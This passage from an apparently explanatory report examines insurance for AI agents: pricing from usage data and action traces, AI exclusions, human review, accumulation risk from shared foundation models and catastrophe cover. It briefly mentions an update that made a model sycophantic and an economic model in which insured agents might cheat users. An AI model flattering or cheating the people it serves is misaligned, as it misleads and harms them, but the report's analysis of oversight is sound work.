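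- **Amount of use:** how many requests the deployer sends to the model and how often it reaches the provider's limits.
- **Set-up:** which model version it uses, how it structures the agent's standing instructions, and how often it replaces its access keys.
- **Safeguards:** whether the provider's content filter is on and how often the provider blocks requests.
- **Type of work:** the ratio of text going in to text coming out, and anonymized summaries of the output, which could show a customer-service agent starting to give financial advice.
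- **Actions:** which tools the agent uses and how often it makes payments or changes other systems. These come partly from traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did during a task, which also show whether the agent stopped for human approval when it should have.

The first group would supply the exposure figure in the formula, and most of the rest would help an insurer adjust the price for the agent's design and behaviour. Trout and colleagues expect audits of high-risk or unusual systems to continue even after the data partnerships begin.

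### The precedent of cyber insurance

The two stages mirror the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Early cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and one-off assessments that soon went out of date. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and some get security data from cloud companies, which makes small policies cheaper to underwrite.

Trout and colleagues argue that active monitoring also reduces losses. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States, they compare the five that paid out the smallest share of premiums in claims with the five that paid out the largest. The gap widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, which they take as a sign that careful insurers had fewer and smaller claims. But because they sort the groups by the same share they compare, luck alone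 would produce some gap, and a bad year would widen it. The German figures are more persuasive. Losses at insured businesses there rose by about 70% over four years, against about 250% across the economy. Still, companies that buy cyber insurance may be more careful than those that don't, just as safer drivers are more likely to accept monitoring.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers make their customers more secure. Insurance can encourage crime, because attackers may expect an insured victim to pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security well enough to reduce risk as well as price it. Trout and colleagues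 see some of the same failings, and blame insurers for keeping incident data to themselves and wording policies inconsistently. By their figures, cyber insurance still covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses.

Cyber insurance therefore provides weaker evidence that monitoring reduces losses than that data partnerships can make monitoring cheaper. The studies of drivers provide stronger evidence that monitoring reduces losses, but they measure how people respond to being monitored.

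### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Businesses can already buy insurance for AI, but only in limited amounts. Some insurers add AI cover to existing policies, while others sell separate policies for harms such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data or copyright infringement. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. CSIS lists the specialists Armilla AI and Testudo Global alongside Trout's company. The largest limits it reports are $25 million to $50 million per customer, far below the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds in one settlement.

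Lemonade's Tesla policy comes close to continuous repricing, since the monthly bill depends on how many miles the software drives. Insurance for business agents seems to be at an earlier stage. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage tool, and Beazley's underwriters ask set questions before offering cover about how a customer manages AI. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging insurers to begin the data partnerships that would let premiums vary with an agent's use.

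Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI losses under ordinary business policies. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for the industry.

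An insurer with approval to add an exclusion may not have added it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in older policies that cover AI losses only because they don't mention AI. Deployers may lose much of that cover when their policies are renewed. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects many deployers to try to buy it back.

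The cover they can buy back may be narrower. Trout and colleagues recommend that even dedicated AI policies exclude losses caused by the foundation model, such as those from outages and false statements, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. A deployer whose chatbot gives a customer false information might then be covered if its own set-up caused the error, but not if the model did. It can be hard to tell which caused the error, and without detailed logs the insurer and the deployer could end up arguing over it.

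## Where the comparison with drivers fails

AI insurers have few claims to learn from, so *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used simulated losses to test whether insurers could use traces to set prices. Its method prices each task separately, based on the customer, the task and what the agent did.

### From a trace to an expected loss

In one example, an agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files, and two more run a test and check the result. The other two make changes. The agent edits the program, then rewrites the database records without a trial run.

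Each action gets a score for how hard it would be to undo, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. The method multiplies this by a second score, which combines how much the action affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused any harm. The database update scores 0.90 and 0.69, which multiply to 0.62. The program edit is easy to undo and has a final score of 0.08, and the other eight actions score 0.

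The score for the whole trace, R, gives 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the riskiest, so that one dangerous step doesn't disappear among many harmless ones. Here R is (0.6 × 0.07) + (0.4 × 0.62) = 0.29. A formula then converts R into a probability:

Chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

With R at 0.29, the chance of failure is 22%. A failure would cost $29,200, so the expected loss is about $6,450. Running costs and a large charge for unusually bad outcomes bring the premium to $12,324. The 3 and the 6 in the formula for the chance of failure are defaults that an insurer would have to adjust for each kind of work. With these defaults, even an agent that only read files would have a 4.7% chance of failure.

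### How accurate the prices are

Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks and compared ways of charging for them. A flat price for everyone using a product differed from a task's true expected loss by $17,700 on average. Basing the price on the customer, the task and the trace reduced the average error to $569.

But these losses were simulated. For each task, the simulation drew a hidden chance of failure, generated a trace that reflected it with some noise, and multiplied the hidden chance by a typical cost to get the "true" loss. The traces were therefore bound to help predict losses. Much of the improvement probably doesn't depend on traces. In the simulation, a financial task has an expected loss of about $75,000 and a document task about $290, so an insurer could remove much of the error just by asking what the agent is for.

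Xu and colleagues also applied their rules to real coding traces. An expert checked 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the dollar amounts are right.

A harder test used 5,000 real coding tasks with known outcomes. The trace score ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.637), compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions did slightly better, at about 68% (0.676), but customers and claims staff would find it harder to see why it gave a task a high score.

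Even this test measured failed tasks, and most failed coding tasks would never lead to an insurance claim. The score can also be misleading, because a customer service agent that does very little may have failed because the company's rules stopped it from acting.

### Better prices and the worst losses

More accurate prices did nothing to reduce the worst losses. Human review did, in calculations on 1,000 real coding traces:

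| Policy tested by Xu and colleagues | Tasks reviewed | Average of the worst 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only, flat or trace-based | None | About $11,000 |
| Review whenever the agent uses a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Review when a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The worst losses fell by 72% when reviews were chosen by weighing their expected saving against their cost, and this took fewer reviews than a simple list of dangerous tools would require. In the database example, an engineer's review would cost about $80, so it would be worth paying for if it prevented even 2% of the expected loss.

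Xu and colleagues calculated the 72% rather than measuring it, because no one stepped in to stop these agents. They assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent, and they used their own rules to set the losses. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the exact percentages.

### Who can respond to a premium

The worst losses stayed the same under every pricing rule because the agents in the calculation took the same actions whatever the premium. Real agents would behave in much the same way, because a model doesn't pay the premium and raising it doesn't change how the model works. A driver who pays more for braking hard, by contrast, can leave a bigger gap to the car in front.

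The deployer does pay for the insurance, and controls much of the risk. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the same foundation model may be fairly safe as a supervised drafting tool and much more dangerous inside a payment system. A deployer can remove an agent's permission to change a live database, or require a person to approve each change. These measures may also last longer than careful driving, since drivers' claims rose again after monitoring ended, while a permission stays removed until someone restores it.

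A deployer's incentive to add safeguards depends on the size of the discount. In the earlier pricing example, good safeguards cut the premium from $93,750 to $75,000, so a deployer would add them for the discount alone only if they cost less than $18,750. Insurance can also encourage a deployer to give an agent riskier work, because the insurer will pay for mistakes. Insurers can limit this moral hazard by making the deployer pay part of every loss.

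A deployer can also switch to a safer model. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely between developers, apparently because their safeguards differed.

Only the developer can fix the model, but a deployer's premium affects the developer only indirectly, if at all. High premiums might drive away some of the developer's customers. But if insurance pays for every loss and the developer bears no liability, Xu and colleagues expect it to spend too little on safety. The developer has a much stronger incentive to make the model safer if injured parties or insurers can recover some of their losses from it.

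*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes giving agents something to lose. An insurer would put up money on an agent's behalf, and the agent would pay a premium and leave a deposit. If the agent cheated a user, the insurer would compensate the user and keep the deposit. In the paper's model, an agent behaves honestly if its deposit plus the value of its future business exceeds what it could gain by cheating. A $500 deposit and $2,000 of future business would deter an agent from cheating to gain $1,000.

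The model assumes that agents are rational and that an arbiter can always tell whether one cheated. The deposit might discourage a person from running a dishonest agent, but it would do little about an agent that deletes a database by mistake, because that agent isn't weighing the loss of the deposit against a gain.

### Updates make old data misleading

People's driving usually changes slowly, so last year's record helps predict how they will drive next year. An AI agent's behaviour can change overnight when a developer updates the model it runs on. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic. A company whose product relied on GPT-4o could have seen its agent's behaviour change twice without changing its own software.

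Agents also improve quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Deployers will probably give agents more important work as the agents improve. Insurers can take a year or more to reflect claims in new prices, and by then the agents involved may no longer be in use.

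An insurer can respond by testing each new version. Xu and colleagues suggest that policies should state whether they cover losses under a new model, and that a major upgrade should trigger a new assessment or a revised premium. Trout and colleagues' quarterly tests would also catch changes the deployer makes, such as new instructions or tools.

Frequent updates leave little time to collect data on any one version. Suppose a deployer's agents perform two million tasks a year, with one costly incident per million tasks, and the model changes every quarter. Each version then performs 500,000 tasks and has a 61% chance of causing no incidents. A version that caused incidents three times as often would still have a 22% chance of causing none. Insurers could learn faster by pooling their records, which Trout and colleagues recommend partly because old data lose their value quickly.

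Updates can help insurers too. A developer that finds a fault can correct it for every customer within days, while a car insurer cannot correct a bad habit in all its drivers at once. Trout and colleagues note that rapid patching leaves hidden faults less time to build up into large losses.

### Shared models and accumulation risk

A car insurer can treat most crashes as separate events. If a driver in California misreads the signs at a construction site, the insurer learns nothing about its customers in Florida. But robotaxis that share software can all make the same mistake. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

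California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) lists the affected markets as Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. These were five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

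Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the pause with the company's claim of a much better safety record than human drivers. A fleet can crash rarely on average and still have the same weakness in every car. If a separate policy had covered lost freeway income in each of the five areas, one fault could have led to five claims on the same day.

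Business agents also share their most important component, the foundation model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80% of the enterprise market for these models, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services agents run on. An insurer could cover a bank, a hospital and a shop in three different countries that all depend on the same model.

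Selling more policies doesn't remove this accumulation risk. Suppose each policy costs an insurer $1,000 in claims in an ordinary year, but there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that raises the cost of every policy to $100,000. The expected cost is (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $100,000) = $1,990 per policy. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for how much the average cost varies in a very large pool. Taking its square root gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far the cost typically falls from what the insurer expects:

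Standard deviation = √(q × (1 − q)) × (bad-year cost − ordinary cost)

Here q is the chance of the shared fault, so the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $99,000, or about $9,850 per policy. It stays near that figure however many AI policies the insurer sells. For the earlier pool of 1,000 drivers, whose crashes were independent, the standard deviation is $69 per driver, and with 100,000 drivers it would fall to $7.

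If this insurer sold 10,000 policies at $2,500 each, it would collect $25 million a year, but in the bad year it would owe $1 billion. It could charge more to build up reserves, but the increase might have to be large. When Xu and colleagues added 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to each premium, the premiums covered claims and running costs in only 24% of their simulations. Adding that full average raised this to 80%, but fewer customers were willing to buy.

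Real losses may be less linked than in the $100,000 example. Each developer offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say that most companies building AI products keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps most when a model stops working, and less when the model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

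Besides excluding failures of the foundation model and keeping limits low, insurers could cap how many of their customers depend on each model. Trout and colleagues say that nobody yet tracks these dependencies systematically, and because three companies supply most of the market, an insurer would have limited room to spread its risk.

### Small errors and rare disasters

Hard braking helps predict crashes because the same habits contribute to both. An AI agent's everyday mistakes may have little connection to its worst possible failure. An insurer that counts how often an agent misquotes a refund policy, for example, learns almost nothing about whether a criminal could use the underlying model to attack a power grid.

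Suppose an AI model causes $10,000 of small losses a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. Its expected loss is $110,000 a year. A new version halves the small losses but doubles the chance of disaster. This raises the expected loss to $205,000 a year, even though the new version will look safer in almost every year.

Instead of relying on small errors, insurers can inspect the safeguards against a disaster directly, as nuclear insurers do. Trout and colleagues report that these insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. An AI insurer could similarly charge a developer less for having strong security or for passing difficult tests for dangerous abilities.

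Inspection can lower the risk of a catastrophe, but someone still has to be able to pay if one happens. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They propose that the leading AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to insist that they take precautions. American nuclear operators already have such a mutual. An AI mutual would have only a few members, though, and an attack that worked against all their models could lead them all to claim at once.

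The mutual could pass some of its risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose value if a specified disaster occurs. Investors would still need a credible estimate of the risk before buying them. In cyber insurance, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

Only governments can cover losses above some level. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes on losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could demand security measures and premium contributions in return for covering the largest losses. Without such conditions, government cover can encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism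 insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has created this moral hazard.

Waiting until after a disaster would also be harmful. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Flights and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

### Why the method needs fixed roles

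Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, meaning a set kind of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. Car trips are similar enough that thousands of past trips help to predict the next one. But a general-purpose agent might translate a letter and then move money, and an insurer could learn very little about the risk of the payments from the agent's translation record.

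The argument for this condition rests on a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs before trace-based prices reliably beat a flat price. That number rises in proportion to how many features are needed to describe a trace. If an insurer records 10 features of each action and a role allows at most 50 actions, a trace has at most 500 features. Allowing 100 actions doubles both that limit and the number of past tasks the insurer might need. An agent that can use any tool for any purpose has no such limit.

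Xu and colleagues acknowledge that software could compress a general-purpose agent's traces into a manageable set of numbers, but they object that an insurance contract has to specify what it covers. If the agent had no defined role, the customer couldn't tell which activities the premium covered, and a claims adjuster couldn't check why the insurer had classed a trace as risky.

Giving an agent a fixed role doesn't guarantee that the theorem applies. The theorem assumes that past tasks are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. Even if the agent's permissions never change, a shared fault can break the first assumption and a model update can break the second.

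The condition also excludes some of the agents that businesses may most want to insure. Xu and colleagues say their method can't price open-ended exploration, systems that improve themselves, or agents that create new goals as they work. An agent with a defined role would be covered only in that role. A deployer that switched an insured coding agent to making medical or financial decisions without the insurer's agreement could lose its cover.
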